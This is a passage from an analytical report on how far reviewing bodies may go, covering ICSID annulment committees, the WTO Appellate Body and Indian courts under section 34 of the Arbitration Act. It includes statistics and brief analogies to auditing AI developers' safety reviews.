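The committee in *Sempra v. Argentina* initially took a narrow view of its role. Argentina sought annulment on four of the five grounds and asked to submit new testimony. ICSID's *Decision on the Argentine Republic's Application for Annulment of the Award* (2010) records that the committee refused the testimony because its review was strictly limited to legal questions about the listed grounds.

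On 29 June 2010, the *Sempra* committee annulled the whole award because of how the tribunal had treated Article XI. The tribunal had concluded that Article XI did not set conditions different from those of customary law. Since Argentina did not meet the customary conditions, the tribunal saw no need for further review under Article XI. The committee held that the conditions did differ. In its view, the tribunal had made Article 25 the primary law in place of the treaty and so had failed to apply the treaty, an error that was obvious from a simple reading of the award. The *CMS* committee had treated much the same flaw as a bad application of Article XI rather than a failure to apply it.

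The *Sempra* committee also declined to rule out that an error of law might, in an exceptional case, be egregious enough to be a manifest excess of powers. American courts have discussed a similar exception for "manifest disregard" of the law. The committee's possible exception is hard to reconcile with the drafters' vote against making manifestly incorrect application of the law a ground for annulment.

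A month later, on 30 July, the *Enron v. Argentina* committee annulled part of another award for a different reason. According to Friedland and Brumpton, the *Sempra* committee had annulled an award because the tribunal equated Article XI with customary law, but the *Enron* committee found no annullable error when its tribunal did the same. It objected instead to how the tribunal had applied Article 25.

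In Enron, the economist Sebastián Edwards testified for the investors that Argentina had other ways to deal with the crisis, and another economist, Nouriel Roubini, disagreed. The tribunal preferred Edwards's evidence and concluded that Argentina's measures were not "the only way". The annulment committee thought the tribunal had skipped several legal questions about what those words meant. It held that the tribunal had exceeded its powers by applying an economist's opinion instead of the law or, if the tribunal had applied the right test, that it had failed to state its reasons.

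The committee said at the outset that an excess of powers must be manifest. Friedland and Brumpton report that none of the 41 paragraphs annulling the finding on necessity uses that word. They also point out that the committee called the tribunal's reasoning "cursory" shortly before it found that there were no reasons. Cursory reasoning can still count as a statement of reasons, at least under the *MINE* test.

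### Did the committees act as appeal courts?

Friedland and Brumpton argue that the *Amco*, *Sempra* and *Enron* committees stated the limits on their powers and then reviewed the awards as if on appeal. In their view, neither the ICSID Convention's text nor its drafting history can explain these decisions, and no wording can stop a committee that is determined to annul. They blame excessive annulment for wasted legal fees, settlements that parties accept out of fear, and sound claims that investors never bring. Their law firm represented the Philippines after another committee had annulled an award in the country's favour, so they had some professional interest in the subject. Their complaints about *Sempra* and *Enron* rest mainly on the texts, though, so readers can check them.

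The defence of such annulments is that a tribunal's power comes from the parties, who agreed to a decision under a certain law, not to whatever three arbitrators think fair. If a committee accepted any mention of the right law as proof that the tribunal had applied it, a tribunal could cite a statute in one sentence and ignore it in the rest of the award, and the parties' agreement would be worthless. Committees agree that a tribunal may commit a manifest excess of powers if it decides by its own sense of fairness without the parties' consent. To detect this, a committee must sometimes look beyond the tribunal's description of what it did. The defence is right about that much, and the same point applies to an auditor who suspects that a safety review was a sham.

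It is less convincing for *Sempra*. To separate a failure to apply the law from a mistake about it, one can suppose that the tribunal's legal view was correct and ask whether the fault would remain. If a tribunal ignores the governing law and decides by its own idea of fairness, the fault remains even if the law would have led to the same result. But if the *Sempra* tribunal was right that Article XI had the same conditions as customary law, by checking those conditions it had also checked Article XI. The committee could find a failure to apply the treaty only after deciding that the tribunal had misread it, which is a question about the merits.

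The tribunal itself saw no need for a further review under Article XI, so a defender of the *Sempra* annulment could argue that the omission was plain on the face of the award. That argument has some force, but the tribunal gave its reason in the same sentence and had discussed Article XI and customary law over 28 paragraphs. The excess is also hard to call obvious, because the *CMS* committee had seen the same approach as a defective application of the law and the *Enron* committee later saw no annullable error in it. The three awards were worded differently, which could account for some of the disagreement, but *Sempra* still looks much more like an appeal than an annulment.

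*Enron* is a closer case because the committee relied on two grounds. If the tribunal was right that any available alternative defeats the defence of necessity, then asking an economist whether alternatives existed was ordinary fact-finding, and the tribunal did not exceed its powers. The complaint about reasons would still partly hold, because the tribunal never explained which legal test it was using.

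Whether that justified annulment depends on the standard a tribunal's reasons must meet. The tribunal wrote that there are always many ways to handle an economic crisis, and that it was hard to believe none was open to Argentina. A reader can follow the step from this to its conclusion that Argentina's measures were not the only way, which is all the *MINE* committee would have required. Under the *Mitchell* test, a committee could reasonably have found the explanation inadequate. The *Enron* committee therefore had a respectable argument on reasons, but the argument depended on reviewing whether the reasons were adequate.

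The same check could help an AI auditor. If the supposed breach would not be a breach had the developer's judgement been right, the auditor is reviewing the judgement. In the invented example, running the test three days early broke the framework whether or not the model was dangerous. A complaint that the developer "did not really consider" the margin between 18% and 20%, however, may no longer hold if the margin was sufficient. This check is an inference from the arbitration cases, and no audit law prescribes it.

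### What committees hold now

After the criticism of *Klöckner* and *Amco*, committees became more careful. In 2005, the committee in *CDC v. Seychelles* approved of a move away from those decisions towards checking only that the proceedings were fundamentally fair. Friedland and Brumpton believe the memory of the criticism had faded by 2010.

Committees took less time to narrow their review again. In September 2011, the committee in *Continental Casualty v. Argentina* rejected the *Amco* committee's approach. It held that if a tribunal applies the law of the right country, a committee should not check whether it found every relevant provision or gave each one enough weight. Even a wrong interpretation of Article XI would be only an error of law. The committee also held that reasons are contradictory only if they cannot be reconciled on any reasonable reading of the award.

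Gavan Griffith presided over both this committee and the *Enron* one, so a complete change of members cannot explain the contrast. But the two cases are imperfect evidence of a change of principle. The *Continental Casualty* tribunal had accepted most of Argentina's defence under Article XI, so this committee's restraint in 2011 and the *Enron* committee's intervention in 2010 both helped Argentina on that point. The 2011 committee also left open whether an egregious error of law could ever be an excess of powers.

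Committees were still citing that exception in 2023. One example is the decision of 8 May 2023 in *BayWa v. Spain*, a dispute about Spain's support for renewable energy. ICSID lists it among the decisions that require an excess of powers to be discernible without elaborate analysis, and also among those that accept that a gross or egregious misapplication of the law may lead to annulment. The committee in *Hydro Energy v. Spain* had taken a similar view of misapplication two months earlier. Other committees reject the exception because it comes too close to an appeal. ICSID takes no position on which view is right, and cites different passages of *Sempra* for each.

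Committees rarely annul awards for failure to apply the proper law. By the end of 2023, applicants had alleged this failure in 90 annulment proceedings, and committees had annulled five awards on that basis, wholly or in part. The five were *Klöckner*, *Amco*, *Sempra*, *Enron* and, in 2017, *Venezuela Holdings v. Venezuela*. Neither *BayWa* nor *Hydro Energy* led to an annulment on this ground. Practice has therefore been narrower since 2010 more because committees have shown restraint than because they agree on how to read the text. A committee that wants to annul for an egregious error of law can still cite recent decisions in support, although the drafters refused in 1964 to include such a ground.

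## ICSID annulment rates, and how reviewers are appointed at ICSID and the WTO

Committees disagree about how broadly to read the five grounds for annulment, but they reject most applications. By the end of 2025, tribunals had issued 523 awards under the ICSID Convention. Committees had annulled 26 of them, nine in full and 17 in part, and rejected 119 other applications, according to ICSID's *Carga de Casos del CIADI* (2026), the Spanish edition of the centre's statistics. Another 48 proceedings ended without a decision. HSF Kramer's *ICSID Caseload Statistics 2026* (2026) reports that ICSID has since published figures to 30 June 2026, but six more months are unlikely to change the totals much.

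### Five per cent or eighteen

The 26 annulments amount to 5% of all awards, 13% of the 193 concluded annulment proceedings, and 18% of the 145 applications that a committee decided. The 5% rate helps an investor judge how safe a new award is, but it is a poor measure of how committees behave, because they cannot annul an award that nobody challenges. The 18% rate is a better measure of how they treat the cases they get.

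Koepp, Kryvoi and Biggs (2021), in *Empirical Study*, counted 19 annulments by early 2021. They put the success rate at about 12% by dividing by all 156 annulment proceedings ever registered, including 35 still pending. Committees had decided 89 applications by then, and 21% of those succeeded. The study came from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law and the law firm Baker Botts.

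ICSID's figures by decade give these rates:

| Period | Awards issued | Applications rejected | Awards annulled | Annulments per decision | Annulments per award issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1980 | 4 | 0 | 0 | none decided | 0% |
| 1981–1990 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 75% | 33% |
| 1991–2000 | 18 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 6% |
| 2001–2010 | 96 | 13 | 8 | 38% | 8% |
| 2011–2020 | 225 | 56 | 7 | 11% | 3% |
| 2021–2025 | 171 | 49 | 7 | 13% | 4% |
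| All | 523 | 119 | 26 | 18% | 5% |

The figures in the last column are approximate because committees often annul awards from an earlier period. The early percentages are based on only five decisions, so they mean very little. But the fall from 38% to 11% after 2010 is probably not due to chance. If annulment had been equally likely in both decades, a drop this large would happen only about once in a hundred times. That calculation assumes the cases are independent, which is not quite true because several arose from the same Argentine crisis.

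Annulment applications rose steeply over the same years. Koepp and colleagues count five in the 1980s, one in the 1990s, 31 in the 2000s and 102 in the 2010s, when losing parties challenged about half of all awards. Committees may have become stricter with applicants after 2010, or applicants may have brought weaker cases.

### Success by ground

Applicants most often allege a manifest excess of powers. Koepp and colleagues found that they did so in almost 90% of completed proceedings and succeeded on that ground in 17% of those. They alleged a failure to state reasons in 80% of proceedings, with a success rate of 15%, and a serious departure from procedure in over 70%, with a success rate of just under 8%. One application succeeded because of how the tribunal had been constituted, and none succeeded on the ground of corruption.

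These percentages are approximate. Koepp and colleagues list 11 successes for excess of powers. That is 17% of about 65 cases, but 90% of the 89 decided applications would be about 80. They also attribute six of the 11 to issues with the applicable law. ICSID counted only five such annulments by the end of 2023, almost three years after their count, so the two counts must classify at least one decision differently. Compiling these statistics requires deciding whether a tribunal misapplied the law or failed to apply it, and that distinction is disputed.

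ICSID's *Annulment Grounds in Concluded Proceedings* lists the separate arguments that applicants made under each ground. In *Enron*, Argentina won two of its nine arguments (22%), and so succeeded on two of the three grounds it invoked and in the case as a whole. The Convention does not allow annulment for a wrong finding of fact, so a party that objects to one has to present the objection under another ground. In a dispute with the French utility EDF, Argentina placed its complaint about the tribunal's treatment of evidence under three grounds and lost on all of them.

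### What a low rate can hide

A committee can examine the merits closely and then reject the application, and the statistics will show only a rejection. On 18 February 2026, for example, a committee refused to annul an award against Romania, which had changed its subsidies for solar power after ten investors had built plants there. Mondaq's *LSG Building Solutions v. Romania* reports that the committee would let the award stand if the tribunal's reasoning was "tenable" and reasonable rather than arbitrary, even if someone else could have read the law differently. That test is lenient, but a committee still has to consider the merits to judge whether the decision was reasonable.

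An annulment can involve less review of the merits than that. In July 2026, a committee annulled a whole award against The Gambia, whose government had nationalised a shrimp farm. Aceris Law's *Annulment Of The West African Aquaculture Award Against The Gambia* (2026) explains that the country's 2010 investment law offered investors ICSID arbitration by name, while its 2015 replacement did not. The tribunal accepted jurisdiction under the 2015 law but relied on the investors' good-faith belief that the earlier offer still stood. The committee found that the tribunal had never explained how that belief gave it jurisdiction under the 2015 law. It annulled the award solely for lack of reasons and took no position on what the Gambian law meant. The explanation would still be missing even if the tribunal did have jurisdiction, so this annulment looks much more like a review of reasons than an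 appeal.

The annulment rate also depends on how readily parties apply. By early 2021, Argentina had sought to annul 16 of the 18 ICSID awards that went against it, Spain 13 of 14 and Venezuela 12 of 14. Koepp and colleagues suggest that some states file as a matter of course, and that many parties file to meet the 120-day deadline or to gain leverage in settlement talks. A state that challenges nearly every loss will bring many hopeless applications, which lowers the success rate even if committees decide cases as they did before.

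Tribunals can also adapt. An arbitrator who has read the *Enron* decision knows that adopting an economist's opinion without first setting out the legal test is risky. Later awards may therefore contain paragraphs written mainly for a future committee. If so, committees could demand more of every award and still annul fewer of them, because tribunals would already have met the demand. We could not detect this by counting annulments. Koepp and colleagues think the quality of awards has arguably improved, but they credit the growing number of earlier awards that tribunals can draw on.

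After annulment, parties took their dispute to a new tribunal in ten of the 19 cases, and by early 2021 the party that had sought annulment had done better in only one of the ten. If committees had mostly annulled awards because the results were wrong, new tribunals should have reached different results more often. The outcomes are equally consistent with committees annulling awards for defects of method and with committees annulling them wrongly.

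### Who chooses an annulment committee

The 1953 draft from which ICSID took its grounds for annulment would have had the International Court of Justice decide annulment requests. As a permanent court, it could have developed a single interpretation of the text. According to ICSID, World Bank staff instead proposed a separate three-member committee for each case. Under Article 52(3) of the Convention, the chair of ICSID's Administrative Council, who is always the president of the World Bank, appoints all three members from the Panel of Arbitrators. Each member state may name four people to this standing list, and the chair may name ten.

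The Convention excludes anyone who sat on the tribunal, shares a nationality with one of its members, or tried to conciliate the same dispute. It also excludes nationals of the state in the dispute and of the investor's home state, and anyone either state put on the list. These exclusions can remove many of the most experienced candidates. If the tribunal had an American, a French and a British member, no one with any of those nationalities could sit on the committee. People with American, French or British nationality alone have received about 26% of all appointments to ICSID cases.

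The parties have much more influence over the tribunal than over the committee. Unless they agree otherwise, each party appoints one arbitrator and they choose the president together. They may pick people who are not on the list. If a seat is still empty after 90 days, either party can ask the chair to fill it. A party can therefore look for an arbitrator whose published views suit its case, but it cannot do this for the committee. Committee members also have no term that someone could refuse to renew.

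Who makes the appointments seems to affect who sits. Since 1972, parties and the arbitrators they appointed have chosen people from North America for 23% of their appointments, compared with 12% for ICSID, according to figures in ICSID (2026) that combine tribunals, committees and conciliators. HSF Kramer notes that only 8% of appointments in the year to June 2026 went to first-time appointees. Someone who sits on a committee this year may well be an arbitrator next year, and a committee of colleagues might then review their award. This could make members reluctant to annul, though the low annulment rate can be explained without assuming that it does.

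### Whether the case law followed the appointments

The evidence is mixed on whether appointments explain the swings in case law. If they did, committees with different members would have taken different approaches, and the same people would have been fairly consistent from case to case. The *CMS* and *Sempra* committees had no members in common and treated much the same flaw in opposite ways. No committee has to follow another, so three new members can always take a different approach. But the interventionist *Enron* committee and the restrained *Continental Casualty* committee had the same president.

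A member's expertise may matter more than any general attitude to annulment. An expert can see errors that others would miss and will find it harder to stay silent about them. The *CMS* committee included James Crawford, who as the International Law Commission's rapporteur had guided its articles on state responsibility to completion. Those articles contain the definition of necessity that the *CMS* tribunal had read into the treaty. Unsurprisingly, the committee criticised the tribunal at length, even though it left that part of the award standing.

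The formal method of appointment stayed the same throughout. The chair appointed the committees that widened the grounds for annulment in the 1980s and in 2010, and also the ones that narrowed them afterwards. The chair could in principle have steered the later decisions by choosing more cautious people in response to criticism, but the public record does not establish that this happened. Criticism by other lawyers explains the retreats at least as well. ICSID's practice of appointing a new committee for each case probably allowed the swings without determining their direction.

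### The WTO Appellate Body: law but not facts

At the World Trade Organization (WTO), states had far more power over who reviewed their cases, and one state used that power to stop the reviews. A panel, usually of three people, first decides whether a state has broken the trade agreements. From 1995, either side could appeal to the Appellate Body. Its seven members served four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them heard each appeal.

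The WTO's dispute settlement rules limit appeals to issues of law in the panel's report and the panel's legal interpretations. Within that limit, the Appellate Body had a stronger remedy than an ICSID committee, because it could reverse the panel's legal conclusions and substitute its own. Correcting errors of law was the Appellate Body's job, whereas an ICSID committee exceeds its mandate by doing so. The Appellate Body would exceed its mandate by re-examining the facts or deciding questions that did not need to be answered to resolve the dispute.

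WTO members appointed the Appellate Body by consensus, so any one of them could block a candidate. The body's reports took effect unless every member, including the state that had won, agreed to reject them. A government therefore had almost no way to stop a ruling it disliked, but it could block the next appointment.

### The American charges and the replies

In 2016, the United States refused to reappoint Seung Wha Chang, the South Korean member of the WTO's Appellate Body, citing appeals he had helped decide. American officials claimed that more than two thirds of the legal analysis in one of them, a dispute over Argentina's financial rules, was unnecessary to the result. The other members replied in a letter that reappointment should not depend on how someone had decided particular cases. They pointed out that three members decide each appeal and that nobody can attribute the report to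 one of them.

From 2017 the United States blocked all new appointments. Two of the last three terms ended on 10 December 2019, which left one member, too few to hear an appeal. In February 2020, the Office of the US Trade Representative set out its reasons in its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization*. It accused the Appellate Body of:

- missing its 90-day deadline without asking the parties
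- letting members finish appeals after their terms had ended
- reviewing panels' findings of fact, including findings about what a country's own law means
- giving opinions on issues it did not need to decide
- treating its earlier reports as precedents that panels had to follow
- reading obligations into the agreements that states had never accepted

The complaints about facts and needless opinions are allegations of drift, since the rules confine appeals to legal issues. A late report is a breach, but it does not widen the review. The claim about new obligations is harder to classify. Its main example is "zeroing", a way of calculating how far an exporter sells below a fair price. If one shipment is priced $10 below the fair price and another $10 above it, the average shortfall is zero. An authority that counts the second shipment as zero instead of minus ten gets an average of $5 and can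 impose a duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against this practice. American officials objected that no text forbids it and that a special rule for such duties obliges reviewers to accept any permissible reading. Defenders answered that the agreement requires a fair comparison for the product as a whole. If the Appellate Body was wrong, it was wrong on a legal issue that its mandate required it to decide, which would be drift only if the special rule took the choice between permissible readings away from the reviewer.

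The charge about domestic law also has a reasonable answer. Whether a statute exists and how national courts apply it are questions of fact, but whether it complies with a treaty is a question of law, which nobody can answer without reading the statute. The Appellate Body reasoned this way in 1997 when it examined India's patent law, in a case that the United States had brought and won. On precedent, defenders argued that exporters need the same words to mean the same thing from one case to the next.

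Other members accepted part of the criticism. In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted a decision that would have reaffirmed the deadline, treated the meaning of domestic law as a question of fact, and barred rulings on issues that neither party had raised. The United States rejected it, arguing that the Appellate Body had ignored clear rules before and that members should first understand why. The European Union, China and India had proposed a single term of six to eight years, which would have removed the threat of non-renewal. The WTO's founding agreement also lets members overrule particular interpretations by a three-quarters vote, but they have never done so.

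### Appeals since 2019

The blockade left the Appellate Body with no members rather than returning it to a narrower role. A losing state can now escape a panel ruling indefinitely by appealing it, because a panel's report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending. States have done so more than two dozen times.

In April 2020, the European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and others set up a replacement, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. It uses an existing WTO rule that lets the parties to a dispute agree to arbitration. Three people from a pool of ten hear each appeal, and the participants choose the pool, so a government outside the arrangement cannot block appointments. The rules also reflect much of the American criticism. Appeals are still limited to issues of law, but arbitrators must now address only issues that the parties have raised and that are necessary to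 resolve the dispute. To meet the 90-day deadline, they may set page limits and propose that the parties drop claims about how the panel assessed the facts.

The arbitrators issued their first award on time in December 2022, in a dispute over Colombian duties on frozen chips from Europe. They issued a second in July 2025, but two awards are too few to show whether the tighter wording limits the arbitrators. By late 2025 the arrangement covered 57 WTO members, counting the European Union and each of its 27 states, but not the United States or India. The Appellate Body appears to remain empty in 2026, and the United States has kept rejecting repeated proposals from about 130 members to start filling the seats.

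## India's public policy ground and its redrafting

ICSID's five grounds have kept the same wording since 1966, so they offer no evidence of whether a clearer text would have restrained the committees. India is a better test because its Parliament rewrote a vague ground for setting aside awards in 2015, after courts had steadily widened its meaning. The new text barred courts from using part of the ground to review the merits.

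### The first, narrow meaning of public policy

Section 34 of India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act 1996 lists the reasons a court may set aside an award made in India. Parliament modelled it on a United Nations template, the UNCITRAL Model Law. Most of the reasons concern the tribunal's authority or procedure, such as failing to notify a party or deciding a dispute that the parties never submitted. The list does not include errors of law or fact, but it does include conflict with "the public policy of India". The original Act did not define that phrase, except to explain that it covered fraud, corruption and two specific breaches of the Act.

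The Supreme Court had already interpreted the phrase narrowly in *Renusagar v. General Electric* (1994), a case about enforcing a foreign award under an earlier statute. It held that a breach of Indian law was not enough to offend public policy. The award had to be contrary to the fundamental policy of Indian law, the interests of India, or justice or morality. But the court took another 20 years to explain what "fundamental policy" covered, as Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ONGC v Western Geco* (2015) notes.

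### Saw Pipes adds patent illegality

The public policy ground widened in a dispute over late steel pipes. Saw Pipes had agreed to deliver them to ONGC, a state-owned oil company, by November 1996, but a strike at European steel mills held up its supplier. ONGC extended the deadline and then withheld about $305,000 and 1.6 million rupees as the damages the contract had fixed for delay. The arbitrators held that ONGC first had to prove that the delay had cost it money. ONGC had not proved this, so they ordered it to repay what it had withheld.

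ONGC lost twice in the Bombay High Court and appealed to the Supreme Court of India. Counsel for Saw Pipes argued that Parliament had deliberately left errors of law out of section 34, since it could have copied the English statute, which allows appeals on points of law. In *Oil & Natural Gas Corporation Ltd vs Saw Pipes Ltd* (2003), the Supreme Court agreed that Parliament should decide how far courts could intervene, but then widened the courts' powers in two ways.

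The court began with the ground on procedure, which lets courts set aside an award if the arbitrators did not follow the procedure in the Act. Section 28 requires arbitrators to decide according to Indian law and the contract. The court treated this duty as part of the procedure, so arbitrators who broke the law or ignored the contract had also broken the rules of procedure and exceeded their jurisdiction. On this reading, almost any legal mistake can become a procedural fault, much as it could for the ICSID committee in *Amco*. The court required only that the fault be "patent" and affect the parties' rights.

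The court then widened "public policy" by adding a fourth category to the three in *Renusagar*. Judges could also set aside an award for "patent illegality", provided the illegality went to the root of the matter. The court reasoned that *Renusagar* concerned an award that was already final, whereas section 34 applies before an award becomes final, when a court needs wider powers. It compared this to the difference between enforcing a judgment and hearing an appeal against it. That comparison assumes the point in dispute, because Saw Pipes was arguing that Parliament had not provided an appeal.

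*Empirical insights into the legal quicksand* (Singh and Malipatil, 2025) also objects that the court relied on cases decided under a 1940 statute, which had let judges reject an award for illegality on its face. The 1996 Act had no such provision. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, had proposed a new ground for substantial errors of law, but Parliament never adopted it.

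In its defence, the court argued that some awards are indefensible. Suppose a contract says that no interest is payable on late payments, and the arbitrator awards interest anyway. If no judge may intervene, a party has to pay money that the contract says it doesn't owe. The court thought that letting such an award stand would frustrate the purpose of arbitration more than a slower procedure would.

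That is persuasive for the invented contract, but in *Saw Pipes* the arbitrators had considered the Supreme Court's own decisions on damages and drawn an arguable conclusion from them. The court still set their award aside. It had justified the new ground by pointing to flagrant mistakes, but in the same case it applied the ground to a debatable one.

Courts also applied the wider meaning to kinds of award that *Saw Pipes* did not concern. According to the Law Commission of India, they extended it to awards from international arbitrations in India and to foreign awards, because the Act used the same phrase for all of them. The Supreme Court later ruled in *Shri Lal Mahal v. Progetto Grano* that the wider meaning did not apply to foreign awards.

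### Western Geco and Associate Builders add reasonableness

In September 2014 the Supreme Court finally explained "fundamental policy", in another case that ONGC brought. The other party, Western Geco, argued that the court could not review the arbitrators' view as if on appeal (Nishith Desai Associates). The court held that fundamental policy requires arbitrators to take a "judicial approach", follow natural justice and avoid any conclusion so irrational that no reasonable person would have reached it.

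As Conventus Law (2015) notes, the last of these requirements is the *Wednesbury* principle, which English courts use to review public bodies. It fits arbitration poorly because citizens need some protection against irrational decisions by officials they did not choose, whereas the parties to an arbitration chose to have arbitrators decide. The ruling also moved section 34 to the third of the four standards of review, under which a judge asks whether the decision was reasonable and so has to examine the merits.

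Two months later, in *Associate Builders v. Delhi Development Authority*, the court held that an award is "perverse" if the arbitrators had no evidence for a finding, relied on something irrelevant or ignored vital evidence. The court was more cautious about contracts and would accept any reading that a fair-minded person could reach. It upheld the award, but IndiaCorpLaw's *Proposed Amendments to Arbitration Law* (2015) criticised the court's passing remarks for opening the way to future litigation. A count of outcomes would class the decision as restrained, even though its definition of perversity gave losing parties several new arguments.

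### What Parliament changed in 2015

The Law Commission had proposed restoring the *Renusagar* meaning in a 2014 report, but without "the interests of India", which it considered vague and open to misuse. *Western Geco* was decided about a month later. In a February 2015 supplementary report, the Commission objected to that ruling and to *Associate Builders* and recommended further changes to section 34, according to Practical Academic's *Supplementary Report of the Law Commission of India on Public Policy* (2015).

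Parliament amended the Act at the end of 2015. The new wording appears in *Section 34 in The Arbitration And Conciliation Act, 1996* (Union of India, 1996):

- An award conflicts with public policy "only if" it involved fraud, corruption or either of the two specific breaches, contravenes the fundamental policy of Indian law, or conflicts with "the most basic notions of morality or justice".
- The test for fundamental policy "shall not entail a review on the merits of the dispute".
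- A new subsection, 34(2A), lets courts set aside a purely domestic award for "patent illegality appearing on the face of the award". They may not do so "merely on the ground of an erroneous application of the law" or by reassessing the evidence.

The ban on reviewing the merits therefore applies to fundamental policy but does not expressly extend to basic notions of justice. Patent illegality has a separate, weaker limit, in which the word "merely" gives a losing party room to argue that the arbitrators' error was worse than a mere error.

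Parliament followed the Law Commission's advice and kept patent illegality as a ground for review. The Commission thought courts had a stronger claim to review domestic awards than international ones, and that people who used arbitration in India could legitimately expect more protection, given conditions in the country. It preferred recognising the power openly to having judges stretch "public policy" to get it. It also quoted Lord Mustill, an English judge, who wrote that standards had declined among at least some participants as international arbitration became a business. He added that a judge who sees a wrong decision must still resist the impulse to decide the case again.

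Parliament thus authorised part of what the court had done in *Saw Pipes*. A judge may now set aside a domestic award for an obvious and fundamental illegality, but exceeds the mandate by using that ground to correct ordinary mistakes.

### Ssangyong applies the limit and finds an exception

In *Ssangyong v. National Highways Authority of India*, decided in May 2019, the Supreme Court interpreted the new text and held that the broad meaning of fundamental policy in *Western Geco* no longer applied (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, *Ssangyong v NHAI*, 2019). A breach of Indian law was no longer enough by itself to set aside an award, and judges could not reassess the evidence as an appeal court would.

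But the court kept the test of perversity, though it moved the test from fundamental policy, where the ban on reviewing the merits now applied, to patent illegality. Judges could therefore still ask whether arbitrators had ignored vital evidence, at least in domestic cases. Singh and Malipatil object that *Associate Builders* had discussed perversity only under fundamental policy, and that the Law Commission had wanted patent illegality in section 34(2A) to mean what it meant in *Saw Pipes*, which did not include perversity.

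*Ssangyong* was an international case because the company was South Korean, so the court could not use patent illegality, but it still set the award aside. The highways authority had issued a circular in February 2013 that changed how it adjusted payments for inflation, and two of the three arbitrators had applied it although Ssangyong had not agreed to it. The court held that imposing a changed contract on an unwilling party violated the most basic notions of justice. It stressed that this ground would justify intervention only in exceptional cases, and upheld the dissenting arbitrator's decision.

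The court could find an injustice only after deciding what the contract meant. If the majority was right that the contract allowed the adjustment, nobody had imposed a new contract on the company, though many readers would sympathise with Ssangyong. The court therefore reviewed the merits, under the one part of public policy where Parliament had not mentioned merits review.

### Delhi Metro: two answers under one text

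The longest test of the amendment came from Delhi's airport railway. A private company, Delhi Airport Metro Express, ran the line under a contract with the state-owned Delhi Metro Rail Corporation (DMRC). In 2012 the company ended the contract, saying DMRC had not repaired structural defects within the 90 days allowed. The government's metro safety commissioner later cleared the line to run, and DMRC argued that this clearance showed the defects had been fixed. The arbitrators considered both the clearance and the line's continued operation irrelevant to whether the company had been entitled to end the contract, according to Wolters Kluwer's *How many bites of the same cherry does it take*. In 2017 they awarded the company about 28 billion rupees plus interest.

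A single judge of the Delhi High Court upheld the award, but two judges of the same court set most of it aside in 2019. The Supreme Court restored the award in September 2021. It criticised a "disturbing tendency" among courts to dissect the facts and then call an award perverse or patently illegal. It later refused to review its judgment.

DMRC then filed a curative petition, a last resort that the Supreme Court allows only to prevent a gross miscarriage of justice. In April 2024 the court reversed its 2021 decision, and the company lost its award. The court held that the arbitrators had ignored vital evidence, the safety clearance, and had not explained why DMRC's repairs did not count as "effective steps" to cure the defects. Under the contract, such steps could be enough to prevent termination.

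The complaint about evidence depends on the merits. If the arbitrators were right that the clearance was irrelevant, they did nothing wrong by disregarding it, so the court first had to decide that the clearance was relevant. The complaint about reasons is stronger, because the arbitrators would have left out a step in their explanation even if the company had been entitled to end the contract.

The judges of 2024 could reply that a public body should not have to pay such a sum under an award that nobody could rationally defend. But the court had upheld the same award under the same section three years earlier, and it is hard to call an illegality "patent" if the country's highest court missed it. The amendment did not settle how closely judges may examine an award before calling it perverse.

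Some practitioners believe that courts have examined awards more closely since the ruling. Mondaq's *Trend of increasing judicial intervention in arbitral award challenge and its impact* gives the example of *Union of India v. Reliance Industries* (Delhi High Court, 2025), which concerned a gas company's award that the arbitrators had made by two votes to one. The High Court cited the Delhi Metro case, analysed the award in detail and overturned a single judge's decision to uphold it. A few selected cases cannot establish a trend, however, and the Supreme Court had interpreted a contract for itself before the curative judgment. Wolters Kluwer's *In Word and Deed* criticises the court for that earlier ruling, which concerned a clause that arbitrators had interpreted liberally after hearing witnesses. The court called their interpretation perverse and substituted its own.

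### What the outcomes show

Two studies have counted how courts decide these challenges, but both begin after the amendment. Freshfields' *No longer cause for laughter and tears* (2020) starts in January 2016 and covers only the Supreme Court. No study appears to compare success rates before and after 2015, so the amendment's effect on them is unknown.

Singh and Malipatil read 699 judgments from 2016 to 2023 in which a party argued patent illegality. The argument succeeded in 205 of them, or 29%. The rate was 18% in the Delhi High Court, 38% in Madras and 47% in Bombay, although all three courts apply the same section. The claim that an award was perverse succeeded in 92 of the 236 cases in which a party raised it.

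Yadav, Pathak and Ganesh (2026), in *Empirical insights on section 34 challenges*, followed all 2,020 petitions they could find that parties filed in the Delhi High Court from 2021 to 2024. The court had closed 781 of them. It had set aside 98 awards completely and altered another 47. Success depended heavily on the ground:

| Ground | Share of challenges | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patent illegality | 38% | 11% |
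| Conflict with public policy | 31% | 9% |
| Dispute outside the tribunal's authority, or invalid arbitration agreement | 11% | 14% |
| Improperly composed tribunal | 6% | 74% |
| No proper notice | 2% | 23% |

The two studies give different success rates for patent illegality partly because of how they chose their cases. Singh and Malipatil searched a law reporter, which tends to publish notable judgments, and covered courts that intervene more often than Delhi's. Yadav and colleagues also counted petitions that the parties withdrew or settled, which made up 27% of closed cases.

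The Delhi court looks less restrained once those petitions are excluded, along with others that it rejected as late or outside its financial limits. It set aside or altered almost a third of the remaining awards (145 of about 450). But it probably intervened in 52 of the 145 because of how the tribunal was composed, often because one party had chosen the arbitrator alone, which the Supreme Court has forbidden. A judge can decide that without looking at the merits. Without those 52 cases, the court intervened in roughly a fifth of the awards.

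Some of the remaining cases involved the merits. Yadav and colleagues found that 16 of 52 successful challenges for patent illegality concerned how the arbitrators had interpreted a contract. They call this substantive review "under the guise of" procedural review. That is too strong as a description of every such case, because a court may set aside an interpretation that no reasonable person could hold. But judges do not apply that standard consistently. In one case that Singh and Malipatil describe, an arbitrator had read "complete blockade of the road" to cover a sharp fall in traffic after damage to a bridge. The Delhi High Court set the award aside because it held that only a literal reading was possible. Four months later, the same court thought an arbitrator had wrongly treated power cuts as an event beyond the parties' control, but let the award stand because a wrong interpretation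 was not patent illegality.

The redrafting seems to have worked best where its words were most specific. After *Ssangyong*, a party could no longer rely on the broad *Western Geco* meaning of fundamental policy, and few public policy challenges in Delhi now succeed. The earlier text had no such limit, so judges could extend "public policy" first to illegality and then to unreasonableness without any change by Parliament. But Parliament also left an exception for patent illegality, and the most common challenges and the perversity test moved there. An exception for obvious errors may be worth having, but a judge applying it must examine the error and decide how obvious it is.

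### From setting awards aside to changing them

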